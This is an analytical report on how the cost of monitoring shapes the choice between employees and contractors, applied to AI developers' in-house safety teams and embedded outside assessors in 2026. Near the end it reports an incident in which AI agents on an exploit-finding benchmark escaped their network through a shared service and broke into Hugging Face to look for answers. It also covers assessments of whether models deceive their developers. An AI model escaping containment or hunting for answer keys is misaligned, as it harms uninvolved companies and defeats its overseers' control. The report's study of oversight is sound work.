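From 1992 to 2009, big contractors had 13.1 injuries per 200,000 hours, against 11.6 for all contractors and 10.8 for operators. Theory suggests that big contractors should be safer, because they have more assets to lose. Their higher rate could reflect harder jobs, better records of minor injuries or less care, and the data are not enough to tell which.

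The regulator also records only each contractor's total hours, not the hours its crews worked at each mine. Pappas and Mark therefore estimated the hours for ten large mines. If a contractor had 34 per cent of its injuries at one mine, they assumed it had worked 34 per cent of its hours there. At five of the ten mines, the contractors' estimated injury rate was at least double the operator's. But this method gives each contractor the same injury rate at every mine, so it cannot show whether a crew was safer where the operator supervised it well. That question matters most for choosing between monitoring and other instruments.

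### Franchised and company-owned restaurants

A fast-food chain owns some of its outlets and franchises others to separate businesses, which pay to use its name and keep most of the profit. So a franchisee gains directly from working hard, but it has a weaker incentive to protect the chain's reputation. If a customer falls ill at one outlet and then avoids the whole chain, the other outlets bear part of the loss. Skimping on hygiene is therefore a moral hazard problem, even though the franchisee's income depends heavily on results.

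Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene*, looked for this problem in 127,111 inspections of 24,304 restaurants in Los Angeles County between July 1995 and December 1998. The sample included 1,655 company-owned chain outlets and 977 franchised ones. Inspectors scored each restaurant out of 100, deducting, for example, 5 points for food at the wrong temperature and 2 for a dirty toilet. Before 1998 customers hardly ever saw the scores, and violations carried no fines. From January 1998 inspectors gave restaurants a grade of A, B or C to display in the window.

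| Average hygiene score | Company-owned, before grades | Franchised, before grades | Company-owned, after grades | Franchised, after grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burger King | 87.0 | 82.1 | 94.0 | 94.1 |
| KFC | 81.5 | 78.1 | 90.8 | 92.0 |
| McDonald's | 81.1 | 81.8 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Taco Bell | 85.4 | 85.4 | 95.3 | 95.6 |
| All chains | 82.9 | 81.8 | 92.7 | 92.9 |

Before the grades were introduced, franchised outlets scored about one point lower on average than company-owned ones. Adjusting for location, size and type of food reduced the gap to 0.6 points, and comparing outlets within the largest chains gave a gap of 0.7. Both estimates are statistically significant but small, at about a third of the points deducted for a dirty toilet. The gap varied widely between chains. Burger King's franchisees scored almost five points lower than its company-owned outlets, while McDonald's franchisees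 scored slightly higher.

The gap vanished after the grades appeared. Following the same restaurants over time, Jin and Leslie found that franchised outlets improved by about 1.1 points more than company-owned ones. They conclude that franchisees had been free-riding on the chain's name and stopped when each outlet's hygiene became visible. Part of the narrowing could reflect all the scores moving closer to 100, but the spread of scores among chain outlets fell by roughly half, which on its own would have left half of the gap.

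Location may explain part of the franchise gap. Brickley and Dark (1987), cited by Jin and Leslie, found that chains were more likely to franchise outlets near freeways, where few customers come back. A restaurant there has less reason to be clean, whoever owns it. Jin and Leslie also used each outlet's score after grading began to adjust for differences in the cost of keeping it clean. With that adjustment, the franchise gap was 1.6 points across the whole county but only 0.2 points, and no longer statistically significant, among outlets in the same city.

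Outlets that changed hands offer a useful comparison, because the building and neighbourhood stayed the same. Before the grades were introduced, 34 outlets went from franchised to company-owned, and their average score rose by 1.3 points. Another 20 went the other way, and their average rose by 4.3 points, though it should have fallen if company ownership makes restaurants cleaner. Jin and Leslie suggest that any new owner makes improvements at first. If that boost is equally large in both directions, it is 2.8 points, and company ownership is 1.5 points worse than franchising. This is weak evidence, because there were so few outlets and scores differed by an average of 8.8 points between two inspections of the same restaurant, but it doesn't support the idea that company ownership makes a restaurant cleaner.

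The gap in labour-law compliance seems to be larger. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Labor Standards Compliance in Low-Wage Industries* summarises David Weil's research on fast food and hotels. Among the top 20 fast-food brands, franchised outlets broke minimum-wage and overtime rules far more often than comparable company-owned ones. Weil attributes this to the same weak interest in the brand.

Chains may also monitor hygiene and the treatment of workers differently. Many carry out their own hygiene inspections, whereas franchise agreements, at least in Canada, generally do not cover how franchisees treat their workers. A franchisee that must follow detailed rules about food can still save money on wages. If this explains the larger gap, it supports monitoring, but it also shows that inspecting one task can lead franchisees to save money on another, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts.

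Bloomberg Law's *Is Franchise Model a Recipe for Fast-Food Wage Violations?* (2016) reports that Weil's explanation remains disputed. One difficulty is that investigators do not pick restaurants at random. In 2010 Weil advised the Labor Department to concentrate on franchisees, particularly those with many outlets. If investigators followed that advice, later counts of violations would include more franchisees for that reason alone.

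Franchisees also differ from one another. Food Manufacturing's *Who Owns That Restaurant?* compared 1,492 quick-service restaurants in the southeastern United States and found that family-owned franchises had more health violations than restaurants owned by a lone founder or a company. The researchers had expected family owners to guard their reputation most carefully.

### Outsiders who check other people's work

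Vehicle inspection stations are a closer match for outside assessors of AI than restaurants or mines are, because a judgment is all they produce. Pierce and Snyder (2012) report in *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts* that 27 American states license competing private firms to inspect cars, while 11 run their own stations. Drivers want their cars to pass, even though other people breathe the pollution. An inspector who wants to please the driver can test a borderline car repeatedly until it passes, or test a cleaner car in its place.

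Pierce and Toffel (2013), in *The Role of Organizational Scope and Governance in Strengthening Private Monitoring*, used millions of emissions tests from one state to compare private inspection stations. All the stations were outsiders applying the same rules, but they differed in their type of organisation and in what they sold besides inspections. Pierce and Toffel found that certain combinations of services and forms of governance made inspections stricter.

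An inspection station's other business can make it stricter or more lenient. A garage that does repairs can earn money from a car that fails, but it may also pass a car to keep a customer who comes in every year for tyres and servicing. A station that belongs to a larger organisation may have to follow standard procedures and face internal checks, and a government penalty could damage its other business too. Stations may therefore differ in strictness, but raw pass rates would not measure these differences well. A station can have a low pass rate because it is strict or because its customers drive old cars, and owners of polluting cars may look for lenient stations.

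Competition for customers may matter more than whether the inspector is an outsider. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *A Case for Smog-Check Monopolies*, studied private inspectors in Chile, where competing stations have an incentive to misreport. They found that giving each local market to a single private firm reduced vehicle emissions substantially and permanently. Firms could still compete for the right to serve the market, but drivers could no longer take a failed car to a rival. Randomly assigning auditors in Gujarat also prevented clients from switching to a rival.

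States that rely on private inspectors also check them. The California Bureau of Automotive Repair, which regulates more than 8,000 stations, tests cars at the roadside and relates the failures to the performance of the station that last certified each car. In Georgia, 691 stations received an undercover audit in 2019 and 25 did not, according to the Georgia Environmental Protection Division's *2019 Annual operations report*. These programmes can monitor large numbers of outsiders at arm's length because a car test is short and standard.

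Stricter separation between testing and repair causes delays. A driver whose car fails at a station that isn't allowed to repair it has to go to a garage and come back, and the car may fail again. The National Academies call this the "ping-pong" effect. An AI developer would face a similar delay if the people who found a flaw were not allowed to help fix it.

People in accounting have long argued about how far to separate such roles. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after major accounting frauds, banned companies from outsourcing internal audit to the outside firm that audits their accounts.

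In *Internal Audit Outsourcing and the Risk of Misleading or Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, Prawitt, Sharp and Wood (2012) questioned whether the ban was wise. A firm that does both jobs learns more about the client, which may help it spot false numbers. But it also earns more from the client, so it may be afraid to challenge it. To see which effect was stronger, they examined the risk of misleading or fraudulent accounts among companies before the ban.

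Cleaner accounts at companies that used one firm for both jobs would not be evidence for outsourcing in general, because that firm already knew the company's books, unlike a new outsider. Better-run companies may also have been more willing to let an outside firm examine their controls. The comparison is useful mainly as a warning that independence and knowledge can conflict, so an outsider with fewer ties to the client is not automatically the better auditor.

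People who read accounts seem to see the same trade-off. *The effects of internal audit structure on perceived financial statement fraud prevention* (2003) reports no difference in readers' confidence between in-house and outsourced teams when both answered to the board's audit committee. Outsourced teams may have seemed more expert, but readers thought these teams knew the company less well. Although the study measured perceptions rather than fraud, it suggests that whom a team reports to can matter more to readers than who employs it, which is relevant to an in-house safety team that reports to a board.

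Companies that outsource internal audit also differ from those that don't. In a 2015 survey reported by Accounting Today, about a third of internal audit departments worldwide outsourced some of their work. Some large companies did so when they needed a particular specialist, while smaller ones often lacked the expertise themselves. A small company may have both weak accounts and an outsourced auditor because it couldn't afford a good finance department.

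### How cheaper monitoring changes who gets the work

Trucking shows how the cost of monitoring affects the choice between employees and outsiders. A driver who owns his truck pays for the wear if he drives it hard, so he has a reason to drive gently when nobody is watching. In this respect, ownership works like a retention. But a company that relies on such drivers has to bargain with them over how they use their trucks, which is costly.

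On-board computers let trucking companies check how their drivers drove. Baker and Hubbard (2004), in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, found that drivers had more commonly owned their trucks on long hauls than on short ones. As the computers spread, driver ownership declined, particularly on long hauls. An earlier version, Baker and Hubbard (2000), also reports that drivers who did not own their trucks drove better with the computers.

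This is the best evidence in this group for the theory that monitoring can replace a financial stake in the outcome. However, companies chose when to install the computers, and a well-managed company may both buy computers and train its drivers better. Still, the change in ownership fits the theory, and the better driving suggests that the companies used the information.

Better information can move work to contractors as well as in-house. Baker and Hubbard (2003), in *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, studied whether shippers used their own trucks or hired a trucking company from 1987 to 1997. On-board computer features that improved drivers' incentives pushed work towards the shippers' own trucks. Features that helped allocate trucks to loads pushed it towards hired carriers, which can fill their trucks with other customers' goods. An AI developer's shared testing software could likewise make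 employees easier to monitor and outside testers easier to use.

The cost of monitoring affects who gets the work, so a gap between employees' and contractors' results can change even when nobody becomes more or less careful. Suppose an AI developer commissions equal numbers of three kinds of test, and someone later finds out how often each kind missed a serious problem. The figures are invented.

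| Kind of test | Before cheap monitoring | After cheap monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to monitor | Employees miss 2% | Employees miss 2% |
| Harder to monitor | Contractors miss 4% | Employees miss 3% |
| Very hard to monitor | Contractors miss 8% | Contractors miss 8% |
| Average for employees | 2% | 2.5% |
| Average for contractors | 6% | 8% |
| Average for all tests | 4.7% | 4.3% |

Cheap monitoring lets the developer bring the middle kind of test in-house, where it improves. Yet the averages for employees and contractors both get worse, and the gap between them grows from 4 points to 5.5. A manager who read only the two averages might conclude that contractors had become careless and bring the last kind of test in-house too, although the table gives no evidence that employees would do it better.

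The bias can also favour contractors. If a developer hires outside specialists for the tests its own staff do badly, a low rate of missed problems among contractors will partly reflect their skill. To isolate the effect of the contract, the developer would have to give some of the same tests to both groups, preferably at random, and have someone else check the results. A sudden rule change, such as the introduction of hygiene grades in Los Angeles, can substitute for this experiment, but it usually changes something other than the employment arrangement.

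### What differs between the tasks

In restaurants and in vehicle inspection, outsiders cut corners when it saved them money or kept a customer, and other people bore much of the harm. Making each outlet's or driver's conduct visible, through a grade in the window or a computer in the cab, seems to have helped. These results don't depend on outsiders being worse people or having weaker incentives in general. Franchisees have strong incentives, but some of those incentives reward spending less on cleaning or wages.

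The studies disagree about whether outsiders start out worse than employees. Contractors in mines died more often than the operators' own employees, but in underground coal mines the contractors' injury rates came to match the employees'. Truck drivers who owned their vehicles had more incentive to drive carefully than employees did, until on-board computers let companies monitor how employees drove. In internal audit, whether to hire an outside firm depends partly on how well it already knows the company.

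Differences in who bears the loss explain much of this disagreement. An owner-driver pays for a damaged engine, a franchisee bears part of the loss from a damaged reputation, and an inspector loses almost nothing when the air is dirty. A testing firm that misses a dangerous capability is most like the inspector, unless its contract or reputation exposes it to the consequences. The trucking result therefore does not mean that using an independent firm for AI tests will by itself make the testers careful.

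Knowledge of the site also matters. A miner new to a mine doesn't know its hazards, whereas a car inspector can use the same machine on every car. Looking for gaps in a developer's internal monitoring likewise requires knowledge of that developer, but an expert judging whether a model's instructions for making a toxin would work already has most of the knowledge she needs.

How a testing firm behaves also depends on what the client wants. In the same year, a firm may work for one company that wants to find flaws before an attacker does and another that just needs a pass, like a driver whose car pollutes too much. The firm's record with the first company is weak evidence of how it will treat the second.

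## How AI developers oversee in-house teams and outside assessors today

Anthropic and OpenAI have published some of the terms under which employees and outsiders check their models. Those terms rely on committees, inspection and control over what people may disclose, and none ties anyone's pay to losses. But the companies choose what to publish, so their private contracts may contain other terms.

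### Committees above the safety team

The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, is one of two bodies at OpenAI that oversee the employees who assess its models. A spokesperson said in 2025 that OpenAI had brought "all governance" of its safety work under this group, whose leaders rotate every year, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Rotation gives a leader less time to form loyalties. Gujarat similarly barred audit firms from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row. But a leader who will soon return to another job in the company may hesitate to anger the executives she will work for.

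The other body is the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI set it up in May 2024 and announced that September that it would become an independent committee of the board, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI disbands another safety team, head advisor for 'AGI Readiness' resigns*. Board members are under less pressure to launch than executives are, but they can act only on the information that reaches them. The committee's oversight therefore depends largely on whether testers can report findings to it without going through their managers, and OpenAI's announcements about outside assessors do not make clear whether they can.

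OpenAI has also reorganised its safety staff often. It disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on long-term risks, in May 2024 and its AGI Readiness team that October. In July 2024 it reassigned Aleksander Madry, who led Preparedness, a team that tracked catastrophic risks from its models. His successor gave up the post in 2025, by which time OpenAI had spread Preparedness work over several teams. A manager who expects to change posts within a year has little reason to fear a flaw that may come to light two years after that. But spreading testers across teams can put them closer to the models they test, so the changes alone do not show that the work got worse.

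Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, left when the company disbanded its AGI readiness team, partly because he wanted to be less biased. He later co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. His reason fits the finding from laboratory studies that internal auditors lean towards the side they work for, though it is only one person's account.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, leads much of its safety work, according to a post of his quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The company writes public and private versions of its risk reports on its models. METR read both versions of the August 2026 report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" in the company's AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown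 calls, research group says*. Someone who had read only the public version would have been much less likely to notice this.

### What employees stand to gain and lose

AI developers commonly pay staff partly in shares, and in November 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. Suppose a tester holds $2 million in her employer's shares and has a finding she is unsure about. Reporting it would delay a launch and lower the share price by 1 per cent, which would cost her $20,000. If she stays silent, there is a 5 per cent chance of an incident that lowers the price by 15 per cent, an expected cost of $15,000. Her shares give her a reason to stay silent unless the chance of an incident is above about 7 per cent. Harm to the public affects this calculation only through the share price.

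None of the 2026 announcements mentions a safety bonus for employees or a pay deduction after an incident. Announcements about outside assessors would rarely cover employees' pay, so this is only weak evidence that no such scheme exists.

Employees who raise concerns may also risk their jobs. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter about the AI industry's lack of whistleblower protection. They wrote that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would not be enough to change this, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. A safety committee is one such structure, and it cannot act on problems that employees are afraid to report.

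### Three dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment, the effort to make models act as people intend. Two of them had helped investigate the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

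Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which examined the same incident from outside. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details of what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that developers were losing the ability to monitor the reasoning of AI agents. Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

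The three then wrote to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They asked the company to keep working with outside researchers and to protect open discussion between those researchers and its staff. They also warned that the dismissals had frightened their former colleagues.

OpenAI replied on October 9 that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and forgives mistakes made in good faith. The statement, in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, also said that OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors. OpenAI declined to discuss the individual cases further, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Balesni and Korbak worried that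 OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR, but it has not yet done so, and in November it named METR as one of its assessors.

The dismissals could make staff more cautious even if OpenAI's account is correct. Employees who do not know what the three dismissed employees did cannot tell which conversations with an assessor are safe. An employee gains little by passing on a useful detail and could lose her job for it, so she will tend to say less than the rules allow. A precise list of forbidden subjects would reduce this problem.

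Crémer's theory suggests that managers who know their staff well will hesitate to punish them. OpenAI did impose a severe penalty here, but for alleged mishandling of information, not careless testing. The case therefore doesn't show whether the company would also penalise a team that stopped its tests too early.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged on September 12, 2026 to let outside assessors work inside the company. On October 15, Anthropic described three tiers of access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Assessors in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. Those in the third tier have similar publication rights and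 access like an employee's.

METR is the only organisation in the third tier. Six of its staff have office space, company computers and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it cannot veto publication but can require redactions in "narrow" categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

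Anthropic withholds the architecture because the assessors may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. For a similar reason, the six assessors work apart from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see their work. This separation protects secrets, but it also prevents METR's other specialists from checking the team's reasoning against the evidence.

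SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and Anthropic will then consider giving it more access and wider publication rights.

Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, agreed in September to test models and their safeguards from inside Anthropic. Its staff are to have access "comparable to an employee's", though the two companies were still working out the details, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly because of the work's "importance and urgency", but says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term, according to The Straits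 Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

The table leaves out terms that these reports do not cover, marking them with a dash.

| Term | METR | SecureBio | Accenture (Faculty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Like that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, with three exclusions | One chapter of the August 2026 risk report | Like an employee's, with details unsettled in September |
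| Who pays | METR | – | Anthropic |
| Who approves staff | – | – | – |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, defined in advance | – | – |
| Right to publish | Yes, with no veto by Anthropic | Only with Anthropic's approval | Unsettled in September |
| Dispute route | METR can criticise redactions in public | – | – |
| Duration | – | – | Investment planned over five years |

Accenture also sells Anthropic's products. In December 2025, Accenture announced that the two companies had formed a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. If Accenture reported that businesses should not trust Claude, it could lose consulting income as well as income from testing.

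More than 100 AI researchers wrote in a letter published on the day of the Accenture announcement that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Anthropic itself lists financial and operational independence among the conditions for assessing advanced models. Accenture is so large that the income from Anthropic may matter less to it than the same sum would to a small nonprofit. Its size also means it could afford a penalty for missing a danger, although neither company has announced one.

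### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement and the assessors' own descriptions at length.

Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will place six people at OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo plans to publish two reports, which will also list the questions it could not assess.

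*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms on which Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will examine how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and the models' raw reasoning. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

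METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can choose its own priorities within the agreed limits. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring system.

Goodfire studies how AI models work internally and will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, which fits Goodfire's main audience. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A purchase would have made the outside assessor an in-house team.

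| Term | Apollo | Transluce | METR | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, with interviews of approved employees | A few models, selected tests and many transcripts | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Models during training |
| Who pays | – | Transluce, while OpenAI covers computing and workspace | METR | – |
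| Who approves staff | – | OpenAI | – | – |
| Redaction | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | – | – |
| Right to publish | Two reports, with limits on what employees say | One report, covering released models only | – | Will publish some of what it learns |
| Dispute route | Apollo can explain how redactions affected its conclusions | OpenAI's contact person, then executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee | – | – |
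| Duration | Four months | Six weeks from early December | – | – |

Transluce can also take a disagreement directly to the board committee if the usual route fails, and the committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings. This gives board members a source of information that executives cannot edit. Executives still control much of what Transluce can examine, because OpenAI decides on access.

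### What embedding changes

Outside testers used to receive mainly the model. In 2025, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given its outside assessors early versions of o3 and the final release candidates. Testers with access to a model can see how it responds to their prompts but not what happened during its training. Apollo could not properly assess whether training had rewarded subversion without records that exist only inside OpenAI.

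Embedded assessors therefore remain unaffiliated but gain some of an employee's easy access to information. Embedding also makes it cheaper for the developer to monitor them, because they work in its offices on its computers. If embedding cut the cost of the contractor's yearly inspection in the earlier invented example from $150,000 to $35,000, inspection would cost less than the $40,000 premium that comes with a near-miss penalty, even though the contractor was still a separate organisation. The hypothesis from reinsurance assumes that affiliation and cheap monitoring go together, but embedding can make monitoring cheaper without affiliation.

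Working closely together can also make an assessor less independent. An embedded assessor is meant to combine the access of Kofman and Lawarree's internal auditor with the independence of their external one. But after four months of sharing an office with the developer's staff, it may feel like a colleague, and it will need the developer's consent for its next assignment.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners answer to a public authority with legal powers, and the bank does not choose who sends them. METR can publish its findings, which bank examiners generally cannot, but it has no power to make Anthropic change anything, so its influence depends on what the public, investors or governments do with the findings.

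### Objections to the access

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that assessors would have "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them by choice, but thinks they fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented them as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government that includes independent assessments of safety controls.

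Some critics focus on whether assessors can talk to employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

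When a developer chooses which employees assessors can interview, the assessors can miss a serious problem even if the developer hides nothing on purpose. Suppose that ten of a developer's 1,000 technical employees know about such a problem, and the developer approves 20 people for interviews without regard to what they know. The chance that those 20 include at least one of the ten is about 18 per cent. It would be higher if the developer approved the people who knew most and lower if the developer had something to hide, but the assessors might not be able to tell which was the case. If every employee could speak to the assessors in private, one willing person among the ten would be enough to tell them about the problem.

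A second restriction is that Apollo can publish what employees tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of a public report, but it may also keep out a concern with no written trace, such as an engineer's impression that her team had rushed a test. Much of what employees know is not the kind of hard evidence that Tirole's supervisor held. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

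OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list and can ask the company for a formal statement about something they learned informally.

Both developers also worry that assessors might carry trade secrets to a rival. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes two precautions that the parties discussed in their negotiations. The developer's employees could observe the assessors at work, and an assessor embedded at one company could be barred from working at another at the same time. The second precaution would leave developers with fewer assessors to choose from in an already small market. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, noted that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments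 of advanced models.

The concern about security has some basis. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they obtained nothing sensitive. An assessor that holds several developers' secrets would be a more attractive target than one that holds none.

This is a good reason to keep architecture and customer data from assessors and to make them use the developer's own computers, but a weaker reason to choose whom they may interview. OpenAI can already redact secrets from the published report, so approving interviewees mainly guards against assessors remembering secrets and repeating them elsewhere. Anthropic faces the same danger, but it excludes a few subjects and lets its staff talk to METR's team about the rest. Nobody has yet published evidence on how freely staff speak in these conversations.

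The terms also changed quickly under negotiation. As late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what assessors could publish, according to people familiar with the talks. By October 8, Anthropic had become more flexible with some assessors. Anthropic disputed that this account described all its discussions, and said it reserved the right to approve reports only when the evaluators were new to its models. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports.

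### Proposals for common terms

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard covers the minimum conditions under which evaluators operate. Transluce will use it to document its conditions at OpenAI in its final report. If several assessors did the same, readers could compare assessments and see which developer had allowed less access. Such a standard does not specify how to test a model, and the Frontier Model Forum attributes inconsistent research designs to the lack of technical standards for testing. Reporting the conditions also does not oblige a developer to improve them.

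The day before Anthropic announced the three tiers, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, to let assessors publish promptly, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Apollo's terms fall short of the first request, because employees who are not on the approved list cannot have a substantive private conversation. Prompt publication matters because a developer can weaken a report by delaying it until the model is out of date. Transluce announced that OpenAI has the right to see the report before release, but gave no deadline for OpenAI's response.

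METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* also proposes three subjects for assessment: a developer's internal incidents and whether training may hide worse ones, whether AI agents inside the company could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI speeds up the company's own research. A fixed list makes it harder for a developer to invite assessors only into areas where it expects good news. This one leaves out dangers such as help with biological weapons, which other assessors would have to cover.

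### Pay without a link to losses

None of the published terms makes anyone's pay depend on a missed failure or a later loss. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, and Transluce accepts none for its pilot. The reports on Accenture describe direct funding with no adjustment for results, and the announcements quoted above do not describe any fees paid to Apollo or Goodfire.

A developer cannot withhold a fee from an unpaid assessor, so a loss-sensitive contract would have to make the assessor pay damages, which a nonprofit might be unable to afford. The AI researchers' letter also rejects any payment that depends on an evaluator's findings. It does not clearly rule out a payment that depends on dangers the evaluator missed, but such a payment would still give the evaluator a financial interest in its own conclusions.

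METR depends instead on donors, though a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months. METR says it takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones. AI companies do give it free use of their models, which it needs for its research. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

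The main thing METR could lose is access. A developer that dislikes a report can decline the next assessment, so even an unpaid assessor has a reason to be agreeable. So far METR has published unwelcome findings, and both companies have still invited it back. This is encouraging, but it does not show whether METR would have written those reports differently if its access had been guaranteed.

Donors and the public can't easily see how hard an unpaid assessor works either. A second organisation could repeat some of the assessor's tests, as the engineers in Gujarat did. Apollo and METR will both look for misaligned behaviour at OpenAI, so one might notice something that the other missed. But they are examining different material, so a difference between their reports would be weak evidence that either had been careless.

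### The first reports

The new agreements had produced no public reports by late November 2026. Transluce was due to start in December. METR had published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report since the October announcement, but labeled neither as the work of its embedded team.

On October 22, METR and Redwood Research published the summary of their summer pilot at OpenAI. They had agreed not to disclose OpenAI's redactions independently, as CNA reported, and they expected more openness in future. The November agreements are better in this respect because Apollo and Transluce can both explain how restrictions affected their conclusions.

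METR also assessed how fast Anthropic was improving its models, working with the company's data from August 12 to October 29. McCandlish described this as separate from the embedded team. METR estimated that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7 times, and METR's corresponding estimate rose to 1.9 partly because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

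Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. METR acknowledged that readers had to trust its judgment more than was ideal.

Anthropic's reason is plausible, and the published conclusion was unflattering to a company whose chief executive had just called for slower progress. But readers cannot tell from the report whether METR interpreted the hidden data well. They know only that METR had no fee at stake, saw the data, reached that conclusion and disclosed that much of the evidence was missing.

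A developer's own report can also change in response to an outside review. In May 2026, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report, with an appendix on the differences between them. METR expected Anthropic to make the changes to the public report that the updated review anticipated. Publishing both versions lets readers see how an assessor's opinion changed during its discussions with the developer.

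## Incident reports from 2026: tests run in-house and tests run by a contractor

The agreements with outside assessors followed a summer in which models broke into the systems of uninvolved companies during several safety tests. OpenAI ran one of these tests on its own computers, and the contractor Irregular built the environments for most of the others. All the tests measured how well a model could attack computer systems. Testers often switch off the safeguards that would block such attacks, so they depend on a closed environment to contain the model.

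### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI described the in-house case in a technical report in August 2026. The company had given AI agents exercises from ExploitGym, a collection of 898 tasks in finding and exploiting software flaws. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software through a shared service inside OpenAI's network. They exploited flaws in that service to reach the internet. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, because they expected to find answers to their exercises there.

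The exercises were part of the problem. The collection included 198 that no model had ever solved, and its creators say that some may be impossible. These 198 make up 22 per cent of the collection but 93 per cent of the exercises the agents discussed with one another. If OpenAI had checked beforehand that each exercise had a solution, the agents would have had less reason to look for answers elsewhere.

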